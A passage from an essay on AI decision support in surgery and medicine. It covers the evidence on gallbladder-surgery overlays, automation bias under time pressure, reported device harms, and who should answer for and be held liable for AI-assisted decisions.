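In step 4, the two outlines overlapped on about 70% of the total area they covered. For outlines of equal size, this means that about 82% of each lies inside the other. Surgeons may agree with each other about as closely, since Cosma and colleagues report the same 70% overlap between human experts who outlined the cystic duct and its artery. But much of the disagreement is probably at the edges of the zone, which surgeons use to decide where to stop.

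The second step gives the software an advantage. In frames from early in an operation, fat still hides the point where the gallbladder meets its duct. The surgeons marked that point partly by looking at later frames, in which dissection had exposed it, so the program can learn to estimate the position of something nobody can see yet. The first step is a disadvantage, because a program trained only on clear frames has no examples of the views in which a surgeon most needs help.

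Overlay colours can mislead because systems use them differently. Sonoda's system shows the alert zone in green, while a Toronto system described in UHN Foundation's *UHNITED to transform surgery using AI* uses green for "go" and red for "no-go". A surgeon who learned on the Toronto system and then switched to Sonoda's could mistake a warning for permission. Cosma and colleagues advise against any display that implies permission to cut, because an overlay can't rule out a duct hidden behind the coloured tissue.

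Overlays are also reaching other kinds of surgery. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorised a system that lays a 3D model of the patient's joint over live video.

### What trials of overlays have measured

Sonoda's team tested the overlay on ten trainees, who had typically done between 60 and 80 gallbladder removals each. The trainees watched ten-second clips, half with the overlay and half without, and answered questions about the last frame. Without the overlay they judged correctly whether an incision point was safe 58% of the time, and with it 90%, or 29 and 45 answers out of 50. Their recognition of the gallbladder's surface rose from 70% to 92%. (The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures, but the improvement is large either way.)

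The 58% is alarming because these trainees often do the operation in emergencies. The 90% is less impressive than it looks because the guideline that defines a safe starting point uses almost the same line as the overlay, so trainees could partly read the answer off the screen. Sonoda and colleagues also didn't test deliberately wrong overlays, and in Morais's experiment with mock overlays, surgeons accepted most of the wrong suggestions. Sonoda's study left out patients with moderate or severe inflammation, and no trainee operated on a patient.

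Overlays can also change surgeons' answers without making them safer. In another video experiment that Cosma and colleagues describe, anatomy overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers. Reviewers judged 70% of these changes to be safer, but not the other 30%, which made up about 8% of all answers.

GoNoGoNet, which marks go and no-go zones, did worse in a later, harder test on new patients. On a measure where 1 is perfect, its score for safe zones fell from 0.70 during development to 0.58. It found only about half of the area that experts considered safe. Together, those figures suggest that roughly a third of what it marked as safe lay outside the experts' safe zone. Its overall accuracy was still 92%, probably because most of each picture is background.

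Researchers also ran GoNoGoNet on videos of 11 operations that had ended in bile duct injury and 11 that hadn't. Surgeons in the injury group had worked outside the "go" zone more often. But some of the movements that caused the injuries were inside it, so a surgeon who stayed inside that zone could still have cut the duct.

No trial has shown that an overlay prevents injuries. Cosma and colleagues searched up to August 2026 and found 39 reports on building or testing such systems. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients, and nobody had randomly assigned patients to surgery with or without AI and measured clinical outcomes. The closest evidence came from three hospitals, where 15 of 18 surgeons achieved better critical views after a video-review system was introduced, though this improvement in how surgeons work may or may not lead to fewer injuries.

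A trial that measured injuries would have to be very large. If major injuries occur in 0.3% of operations and an overlay halves that rate, researchers would need more than 15,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the reduction.

Small live tests can also overstate how well software performs. In one, software judged the critical view during 40 planned operations and correctly withheld approval in all six where the surgeon had not achieved it. Software that wrongly approved a third of such cases would still get six in a row right about 9% of the time. O'Keeffe (2026) writes in *The digital scalpel* that almost all the evidence comes from planned operations on gallbladders with little inflammation, where a good surgeon least needs help.

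### Advice with a ten-second limit

Unlike these studies, Aubreville's pathology experiment isolates the effect of time pressure. In it, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had ten seconds to judge each image in half of the set.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
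| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted fully) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements that wrong advice overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Experts seem to have relied more on the AI in general when they were under time pressure. Wrong advice overturned their correct judgements no more often than it did without pressure, but the resulting errors were larger, as we would expect if hurried experts moved further towards every estimate they saw. Chance could account for much of that difference, because each column has only 19 cases.

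On average the extra reliance did no harm, and hurried experts with AI were slightly more accurate than unhurried experts without it. Results were worse around the one threshold where the estimate affects a decision, 25% tumour cells, below which a common genetic test becomes unreliable. The AI led experts to move their estimates across that threshold 67 times, and 38 of those changes were wrong.

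The same team's *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) supports the same conclusion. Experts usually followed advice more closely when it was near their own first estimate, and time pressure weakened that habit. Evidence from outside medicine conflicts, with some studies finding less reliance under pressure. A countdown over a still image is also milder pressure than a bleeding artery. If the pattern does carry over to surgery, time pressure would increase both the usefulness of a good overlay and the danger of a bad one.

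### Deliberately unsafe advice in intensive care

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues varied how dangerous the advice was and set no time limit. Thirty-eight physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock ward, with a mannequin, a monitor, a chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommendation, and chose again. The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves and made two of them dangerously high or low.

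The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have stopped or sought senior help on 92% of the unsafe ones, letting about 6 of 76 through. They did far better than the surgeons did with the gallbladder frames, but the physicians had time, had already chosen their own doses, and were shown extreme errors.

The physicians' behaviour was less reassuring in two respects. They looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look again at the patient's monitor or chart to find out why. The safety of the advice also made no significant difference to how far they moved their own doses towards it, so a physician may reject a recommendation and still adjust the dose towards it.

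In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. This changed the dose only 5% of the time. Such firmness protects the patient when the doctor is right, but it could also lead a surgeon who has mistaken one duct for another to dismiss an assistant who speaks up.

Doctors can also improve on poor advice when they have time to think. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect recommendations for six complex decisions. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. The researchers think the advice prompted physicians to reconsider, but a surgeon about to cut a duct has less time to do so.

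### Can the team recover from a mistake?

A mistake is recoverable if the team can notice it, stop its cause and rescue the patient before the harm becomes permanent. In other words,

time to notice + time to stop + time to rescue < time until permanent harm

When a drug pump runs too fast, there is often time to correct the error. The patient's blood pressure climbs on the monitor, an alarm sounds, and a nurse turns the pump down. A cut through the common bile duct leaves no time for correction, because the harm is done as soon as the scissors close.

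A check is therefore most useful just before the surgeon cuts. Surgeons normally clip a duct before cutting it, and they can still remove the clips. According to O’Keeffe, the best-validated way to clarify the anatomy in a remote hospital is a dye that makes the bile ducts glow under near-infrared light. If doubt remains, the surgeon can remove only part of the gallbladder or switch to open surgery. An overlay that prompted one of these steps at the right moment would help more than one that coloured the screen throughout the operation.

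The consequences of cutting a bile duct depend largely on which duct it was. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* explains that doctors can often treat a small leak without another operation, but a severed main duct usually requires surgery to join the remaining duct to a loop of bowel. Most patients survive, but they may need repeated treatment for years.

Software failures also differ in how easily a surgeon notices them. A blank or frozen overlay is obvious, and a surgeon who has kept up the skill of operating without it can carry on. A misplaced zone looks exactly like a correct one. The surgeon can hide it in a second, but only after seeing it. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that AI can strengthen a conclusion the surgeon has already reached. If the surgeon had misread a duct, that would reinforce the illusion Way described.

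Cosma and colleagues want the software to show nothing when the image is poor, and surgeons to treat a blank screen as a lack of information rather than an all-clear. They found that studies reported delays, breakdowns and surgeons' overrides inconsistently, so nobody can yet say how often a team would have to recover from a failure.

### Reported harms

The most serious public claims concern sinus surgery, where surgeons work close to the brain and its arteries. A February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system.

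In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and adverse events, describing injuries to at least ten people. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

Reports per year therefore rose about ninefold. That is a good reason to investigate, but an injury rate can't be calculated without the number of operations. Hospitals may have used the system far more, or staff may have become more willing to report problems. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one event, and it warns that reports alone can't establish blame.

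Two patients who had strokes have sued. Erin Ralph, who had surgery in June 2022, alleges that the system misdirected her surgeon and that he injured an artery supplying her brain. Donna Fernihough makes a similar claim about an operation in May 2023, and alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the device is not the only factor the cases share.

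Nobody has established the cause. An investigator would have to show that the screen showed the instrument in the wrong place, that the AI was responsible for the error, and that the surgeon would otherwise have avoided the artery. The AI's responsibility may be the hardest of these to prove. Acclarent says the AI labels anatomy and plans a path, but the reported failures mostly concern the instrument's position, which another part of the system may have calculated.

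The AI Incident Database (2026) also lists Ralph's case, but its entry draws on Reuters and court filings, so it adds no independent evidence of the cause.

There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed one. The company may be right, but it was reviewing its own product.

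Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 across all the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list. Only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That could undercount AI failures, because a surgeon who follows a wrong overlay may report a surgical complication without suspecting the software.

The FDA has lost some of the people who could look into this. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, though the government says its standards have not changed. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include guidance on AI and surgical robots. For cases like Ralph's, the most useful requirement would be a recording of what the software displayed, matched to the video of the operation.

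## Must a human being answer for the decision?

A surgeon who often follows wrong advice, and may have only seconds to spot it, is an imperfect safeguard. Many doctors still want surgeons to have the final say, because they believe a person should have to answer for a decision that can kill somebody. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argued for this view in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026.

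### The argument from ownership

According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. Their argument is about what to do after the diagnosis, and it has four premises:

1. Choosing a treatment under uncertainty has no single correct answer.
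2. Somebody therefore has to own the risk of the choice and answer for what follows.
3. People own a decision only if they reason about it themselves and have a stake in how it turns out.
4. An AI has no stake in how anything turns out.

They conclude that clinicians cannot hand this role to AI, however accurate it becomes.

They think there is no single correct answer, because guidelines and trials describe the patients researchers studied. Ellen may be frailer than anyone in the trials of her operation, or may want something the trials didn't measure. A good doctor will sometimes depart from the guideline for such a patient, and Parsons and Rodman write that "someone must answer for that deviation." They also think having a stake in the result improves the decision. Clinicians who know they will answer for the result weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and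 those who expect to see the patient again consider which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

Parsons and Rodman's test requires a doctor to reason about the case, so a surgeon who approves whatever the program recommends does not own the decision, even if he signs for it. They are therefore not defending every arrangement in which a doctor signs for the decision, and a clinic that gives its doctors no time to think would fail their test.

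Even if all four premises are true, they show only that an AI can't own a decision. The argument needs a further premise to show that the owner must be the treating clinician, rather than the hospital or the company that made the software.

### Could a hospital or a company answer instead?

A hospital can compensate a patient. Unlike one surgeon, it can also protect future patients by withdrawing a faulty calculator from every ward on the same day. The developer can repair the calculator, and an insurer can refuse to cover hospitals that use untested software. The AMA doesn't think doctors should answer alone either. In October 2026 it published a framework that splits liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

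The treating clinician is the wrong person to answer for some failures. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, the report of an international panel of experts, discusses an Optum program that US hospitals used to direct extra care to the patients who needed it most. The program used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. As a result, it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients, although it did not use race as an input. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen this disparity, and the doctors had not chosen to measure need by cost.

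Institutions are worse at answering for a particular choice. If Ellen dies, her daughter will want to know why her mother had the operation that week, and the hospital can tell her only if somebody thought about that decision. Responsibility can also disappear inside an organisation when one committee buys the software, another sets the cut-off and a contractor installs the update, because each can blame the others.

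An institution's stake may not match the patient's either. An insurer has a stake in Ellen's outcome, but also in what her care costs. The panel borrows from the philosophers Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit the idea that trustworthy institutions respond to the reasons people have for relying on them. Patients rely on a program like Optum's to direct care to those who need it. A hospital that introduced one to save money would not meet this standard, even if the program's predictions were accurate.

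So a hospital can answer for a system, and often should. It could also answer for a single decision if it appointed someone to examine the case and talk to the family. Parsons and Rodman could object that this person would be explaining a choice nobody had made. Some families might accept that, especially if the explanation was honest and the hospital corrected the fault, but others would feel the person was only speaking on the hospital's behalf.

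### A stake that works against the patient

Doctors who will answer for a result may protect themselves instead of the patient. Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid blame, or turning away patients who are likely to do badly. In *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005), Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania, and 93% said they practised it. Those doctors were facing steep rises in insurance premiums, which gave them a reason to overstate the problem.

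The evidence on turning patients away comes from heart surgery. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing surgeons' death rates in the 1990s. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that bypass operations then shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker heart patients did worse. A surgeon in Ellen's town who faced the same publicity would have a personal reason to call her unsuitable.

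AI can make this worse. Suppose software flags a spot on a lung scan that the doctor thinks has only a 1% chance of being cancer. For the patient, let the harm of a needless biopsy (*H*) be 1 unit and the benefit of finding a cancer (*B*) be 19. By the earlier formula, *H* / (*H* + *B*), her threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so she should not have the biopsy. But a needless biopsy does the doctor himself almost no harm, while a cancer missed after he overruled the software could lead to a lawsuit. His own *H* is close to zero, so his threshold is too, and he orders the biopsy.

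This objection weakens the claim that having a stake improves decisions, but how much depends on what the doctor has to answer for. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully mainly when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know and who cares more about how they decided than about the result. A hospital that asks surgeons to explain their reasoning comes closer to these conditions than one that ranks them by patient deaths.

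Taking the doctor out of the decision wouldn't end the fear of blame. A developer worried about lawsuits can set the software to flag nearly every spot, and every patient would then receive defensive care.

### If AI decides better

The hardest objection for Parsons and Rodman is that more patients may die if a human makes the decision. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI alone will probably give better care than doctors do, whether or not the doctors use AI, in five kinds of mental work: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing what guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease. They expect the AI to perform worse when a human corrects its errors.

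The main evidence in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining humans with AI improved results when the humans were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

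Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The AMA, which insists on a physician's judgement, also has an interest, because it represents the people such systems might replace. These interests do not show that either argument is wrong.

Suppose that in 1,000 treatment decisions, clinicians would make 50 serious errors and AI alone would make 30, with each error harming one patient. A hospital that insists on clinicians so that a person can answer for each decision is accepting 20 more of these errors. What could justify the additional harm?

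It might seem that the hospital can avoid the choice by having a clinician check the AI. Suppose the clinician corrects a share *c* of the AI's 30 errors, but turns a share *r* of its 970 good decisions into serious errors. The total is then

30 × (1 − *c*) + 970 × *r*

and it is below 30 only if 970*r* is less than 30*c*. A clinician who corrects 12 of the 30 errors must spoil fewer than 12 of the 970 good decisions, or about one in 80. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more good decisions to spoil.

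Some clinicians using AI can still make fewer errors than the AI alone, as they did in the study of 200 knees, probably because they had more information about the patient. The meta-analysis describes an average, so a hospital can't use it to predict what will happen when its clinicians know something that the AI does not.

The two totals may also leave out some of the harm. If a panel of experts decides what counts as a serious error, it would credit an AI with a good decision for sending Ellen for a well-chosen operation, even if she would have refused had anyone asked about the birth. If AI alone produced over 20 more such cases per 1,000 than clinicians do, the clinicians would be better after all, but nobody has measured this. The argument would also be a poor one for clinicians who don't ask, and software could be designed to ask every time.

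The AI may make most of its errors on one group of patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a group that was rare in the AI's training data.

| Serious errors | Clinicians | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 100 patients in the group | 5 | 21 |
| Among the other 900 | 45 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 30 |

The AI is better on average but more than four times as dangerous for this group. That is a reason to have clinicians decide for these patients, but not for everybody. If clinicians decided for these 100 patients and the AI for the other 900, there would be 14 serious errors.

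Patients might choose the extra risk. Ellen could reasonably prefer a human decision with a 5% risk of serious error to an AI decision with a 3% risk, just as she can refuse an operation that would probably help her. But a hospital that makes this choice for all 1,000 patients without telling them cannot appeal to their consent.

If none of this applies, the only remaining reason to require a human to answer for each decision is that it is good in itself. The hospital would find this hard to explain to one of the 20, because it would have to tell her that she was harmed by a method it knew to be worse, so that a person could answer for the decision and apologise to her.

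Parsons and Rodman can fairly reply that the example assumes we can count the errors, whereas their argument starts from choices that have no correct answer. The two sides really disagree about how much of medicine consists of such choices. In one trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite, real patients with diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But an insulin dose has a measurable target, unlike Ellen's choice between surgery and waiting.

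Even for tasks with a target, the numbers in the example are more certain than any that hospitals now have. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies to the *JAMA* essay that much of its evidence comes from simulated patients and measures steps in care rather than health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial supports his general point, but the AI was advising clinicians who still made the decisions. Emanuel and colleagues could reply that this arrangement wastes a good system's advice.

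Where AI alone proves safer for real patients, a human can still answer for choosing to use it and for monitoring how it performs. The 30 patients it harms are also owed an explanation.

### Harm that nobody could have foreseen

It is not obvious who should answer for a decision made with a machine that learns from data. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that such machines break the usual link between control and blame. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they could have known what it would do and could have acted differently. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict everything it will do. Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some harms.

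Suppose the calculator gives Ellen the wrong risk because of a pattern in its training data that no one had noticed. The developer had tested the calculator thoroughly, the hospital had tested it again on local patients, and the surgeon had no reason to doubt the figure. It seems unfair to blame the surgeon, even though it makes no sense to blame the calculator instead.

One common reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing how it will turn out. The developer could not predict this error but knew the calculator would make some, and sold it anyway. Most medical AI also stays fixed between updates, unlike the machines that worried Matthias most, which keep learning in use. Its makers can measure how often each version fails, even if they can't predict which patients it will fail.

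Other philosophers deny that a lack of blame leaves a gap. Patients have always suffered harms that were nobody's fault, such as a first allergic reaction to a drug, and doctors still have to explain what happened. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from the duty to explain oneself to those affected, the duty of institutions to answer to the public, and the duty to prevent future harm. In Ellen's case nobody may be to blame, but the surgeon can still explain his decision and the hospital can warn others about the calculator. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) similarly argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with AI.

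These replies seem right about most medical harm. They work less well if no one can find out why the AI gave its answer, because whoever has the duty to explain can then say little. Ellen's daughter would learn only that the calculator was wrong and that the hospital is sorry.

Someone could also agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever a system does. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) proposed that a senior person voluntarily accept this role for military robots. Parsons and Rodman give the clinician a similar role but also require the clinician to reason about each case. Without that requirement, a hospital could assign responsibility just by getting someone to sign for the system's decisions.

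### Blame for the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that in some automated systems the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and that this protects the system's reputation.

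Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their control panel showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators made mistakes, partly because the panel was misleading. A surgeon who cuts where an overlay has wrongly marked the tissue as safe could be in a similar position.

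Surveys suggest that clinicians are right to worry about this. Leivaditis and colleagues describe one by Khullar and colleagues that asked who should be responsible for an AI-assisted error. Clinicians were the most common answer, chosen by 66.0% of the US public and 57.3% of physicians. Fewer chose the software's vendor (32.9% of the public and 43.8% of physicians). People could choose more than one party, and many may have imagined a doctor who should have caught the error, so these answers don't prove that they would blame a doctor who had no chance of catching it.

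Medical Economics reported in 2025 on researchers who call the doctor's position "no-win", because doctors must rely on tools they may not fully understand and still answer for the results. One researcher, Christopher Myers, compared this to expecting a pilot to design an aircraft while flying it. The comparison exaggerates a little, since a doctor can know when a tool tends to fail without knowing how it works, but somebody has to give the doctor that information.

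A fair rule would be to blame a clinician for an AI's error only if they had the information to recognise it, the time to act, and the authority to overrule the software without being punished. A surgeon who had all three and ignored a warning sign deserves blame, but if the hospital allows ten seconds per case and reprimands the surgeon for disagreeing with the software, most of the blame belongs to the hospital. Parsons and Rodman's own premise supports this rule, because a clinician who had no chance to reason about the decision never owned it.

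### Relying on a machine and trusting it

Some philosophers think that patients lose something when they depend on AI, even if it never fails them. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that patients can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He draws on Annette Baier, who in 1986 described trust as reliance on another person's good will towards us, rather than on their dependable habits. In Hatherley's example, a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so next Monday, but he doesn't trust her to. A man in chronic pain does trust the doctor who has supported him for 15 years, because he expects her to want to help.

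On this account, AI isn't a proper object of trust because it has no motives, and so can't have good will, and because it can't take on an obligation. When a patient trusts a doctor to do something, the doctor acquires a duty to try. If an AI misses a fatal disease, however, we look for a designer, a clinician or a hospital to blame.

Hatherley worries that as AI improves, patients will depend less on a person who can care about them, because doctors ought to defer to a system that is reliably better than they are. He grants that an AI used like a stethoscope would hardly affect trust, because the patient would still be trusting the doctor's judgement. The loss of trust therefore depends on how much of the judgement doctors hand to the AI.

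Critics of this view mostly define trust differently. Some define it as relying on something without closely monitoring it, which people can do with a machine. By that definition, a radiologist who has stopped double-checking the software trusts it. Such trust is not always worth having, because this is also how automation bias begins. *Trust in Medical AI*, a paper on diabetes apps, distinguishes trust between humans from trust between humans and AI, but argues that the two share a core of reliance, vulnerability and adherence to ethical principles.

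*Intentional machines* offers a more interesting defence, in which trust in AI includes a judgement about the human intentions built into it. A calculator has no intentions, but its designers may have wanted to help patients or to save money by keeping them out of expensive beds. A patient can therefore have good reason to distrust software that works exactly as its designers intended. On this view, trust in AI is partly trust in people. Igoumenidis and Velonaki likewise say that trusting AI essentially means trusting the people who designed it and those who use it.

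Some patients already seem to think this way. Benjamin, one of the Norwegian men whom Berger and colleagues interviewed, based his trust on earlier treatment for a hernia, a knee and a shoulder. The interviewers concluded that such trust extended to the technology the hospital used.

Much of this dispute is about the word "trust", since no one claims that a risk calculator cares about Ellen. Hatherley is right that it can't owe her anything, but that doesn't mean she should always prefer someone who can. A kind surgeon with poor judgement may be more dangerous than a reliable program. *Between map and maze* summarises the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that we should work on making people and institutions trustworthy rather than on persuading others to trust them more. For Ellen, that means having someone who will tell her when the program doesn't suit her case and will still be there if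 it turns out to be wrong.

### Dividing the duties

If neither the surgeon nor the software can answer for everything, the duties have to be divided. In September 2026, Leivaditis and colleagues proposed a way to divide them in heart and lung surgery. They want to rule out "the AI told me to" as a doctor's excuse, and to stop hospitals and companies from using surgeons as a "liability sink" for failures that surgeons can't control.

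| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Surgeon and team | Judge whether the output applies to this patient, accept or reject it for stated reasons, explain the decision, and take over if the software fails |
| Developer | Design and test the system, warn of its limits, and control updates |
| Hospital | Choose and test it locally, decide who may use it, track versions, monitor results, and respond to incidents |
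| Regulator | Authorise it and watch for problems after it is in use |
| Patient | Set the goals, decide which trade-offs are acceptable, and accept or refuse treatment |

Leivaditis and colleagues call the surgeon's duties non-delegable: he may use AI to help with them but can't hand them over to it. The duties of developers, hospitals and regulators are distributed, because no single party could carry out all of them. The patient's authority is non-transferable, so a better prediction does not give anyone else the right to decide what Ellen should value.

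Surgeons seem willing to accept their share of responsibility. In focus groups held by Duffourc and colleagues, 18 surgeons from the European Union and the United States agreed that they remain responsible when they use AI, but they also raised the need for governance and manufacturers' uncertain position.

A weak point in this division is calibration, which Leivaditis and colleagues include among the things the surgeon must check before using a model. A duty should fall only on someone who can carry it out, and the surgeon can't check calibration from the patients he happens to remember. The hospital has to compare hundreds of predictions with what happened and give him the result. If it doesn't, he is back in the crumple zone, held responsible for a check he couldn't make.

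The list of non-delegable duties may also need to change. It includes recognising that a system has failed, but a second program might detect some failures sooner than a tired surgeon would. The surgeon could then delegate much of the monitoring and keep the duty to act on what the program detects.

Decisions to stop treatment show why all of these parties are needed. Suppose Ellen is in intensive care after her operation, and a model gives her a 5% chance of survival. Leivaditis and colleagues say that such a figure may inform a decision to withdraw treatment but should not determine it, because acting on the prediction can make it come true. Suppose 100 patients have the same 5% estimate, but 20 of them would survive with full treatment. If their doctors stop treatment for all of them, all 100 die. The hospital expected five survivors and sees none, so it concludes that the model was slightly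 too hopeful. It could discover the mistake by following patients whose treatment continued despite the prediction, perhaps because a doctor doubted the figure or a daughter said that her mother would have wanted more time.

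## Who is held liable when an AI-assisted decision harms a patient?

If Ellen dies, her daughter may want compensation as well as an explanation. A fair division of duties doesn't settle who has to pay. She could sue the surgeon, the hospital or the company that made the calculator, but she would have to prove something different against each.

### What a malpractice claim has to prove

Malpractice is professional negligence, and a claim against the surgeon has four parts.

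1. Duty: the surgeon owed Ellen proper care. Nobody disputes this once he has taken her on as a patient.
2. Breach: he fell below the standard of care.
3. Causation: the breach caused the harm. The daughter usually has to show that this is more likely than not.
4. Harm: Ellen suffered a loss for which courts award compensation.

Ellen's death proves only the fourth part. In their white paper for the surgical society SAGES, Hashimoto and colleagues point out that an unavoidable complication doesn't automatically make anyone liable if the surgeon explained the risk beforehand.

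Causation can defeat a claim even when somebody clearly made a mistake. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had taken a cancerous lump for a harmless one, and the delay cut the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Of 100 such patients, 58 would not have been cured anyway, and after the delay the number is 75. The delay therefore accounts for only 17 of those 75 failures. The patient couldn't show that it had probably cost him his cure, and he lost. (Many US states do allow compensation for a lost chance.)

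Faulty software could lower the chance of survival for many patients at once. Suppose an update lowers it from 42% to 37% for 1,000 patients. About 50 more of them will die, but 630 will die in total, so no single family can show that the update probably killed their relative.

### Following or rejecting the advice

Suppose a program advises Ellen's surgeon to postpone her operation because her blood tests suggest an infection. He can follow or reject the advice, which may turn out to be right or wrong.

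| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He follows it and waits | Antibiotics clear the infection, and the later operation succeeds | Ellen had no infection, and she dies while waiting |
| He rejects it and operates | The infection spreads to the new valve, and she dies | The operation succeeds |

Only two of the four cases lead to a lawsuit. In both, the court must judge the surgeon on what he knew at the time, even though everyone in the courtroom now knows which decision was right.

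The surgeon was negligent to follow wrong advice from the program if a reasonably careful surgeon would have noticed the error, for instance because the blood tests belonged to another patient. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have found doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software, because doctors must verify critical information themselves. But if no surgeon could have spotted the error, he probably met the standard of care, and the daughter will have to bring her claim against the hospital or the developer.

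If the surgeon rejected the program's correct advice, his reasons matter most. He has a good defence if he examined Ellen, repeated the test and found nothing. His defence is much weaker if he never opened the program's report, at least if his colleagues normally read such reports.

Liability also depends on whether the AI recommended the usual treatment. Some legal scholars have argued that negligence law favours the usual treatment, so a doctor who follows an AI's advice to depart from it takes a legal risk, while a doctor who keeps to it is fairly safe even if the AI was right. That would discourage doctors from using AI in the cases where it could improve on the usual treatment.

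### Could surgeons become negligent for not using AI?

The standard of care changes as practice changes. Today an expert witness could truthfully tell a court that most competent surgeons operate without AI advice. If trials showed that a program saved lives, professional guidelines recommended it and most hospitals bought it, the witness would have to say that most competent surgeons use it, and a surgeon who had ignored it would need to explain why.

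A court can find doctors negligent even if they followed their profession's usual practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a simple pressure test for glaucoma, even though the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Few other courts have gone that far. In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, but since the *Bolitho* case the court must also be satisfied that their opinion has a logical basis. Under that rule, surgeons can avoid AI without being negligent as long as enough respectable colleagues also avoid it and there is a sensible reason to do so.

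Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, notes that older decision-support software has helped hospitals prevent injuries and malpractice claims, and that people could eventually see refusing to adopt new tools as harmful. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that continuing to ignore a well-tested system without good reason can be as irresponsible as following it blindly.

On present evidence, breast screening is much closer than surgery to the point where doctors would have a duty to consult AI. The MASAI trial supports AI in screening, while no trial has shown that an AI overlay used in surgery prevents bile duct injuries. A duty to consult a program would not be a duty to obey it, just as doctors have to read a radiologist's report but may disagree with it.

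### The surgeon, the hospital and the developer

Hashimoto and colleagues group the risks of surgical AI by source: the system itself, how clinicians use it, and how a hospital introduces and maintains it. These sources roughly match the three possible defendants: the developer, the clinician and the hospital.

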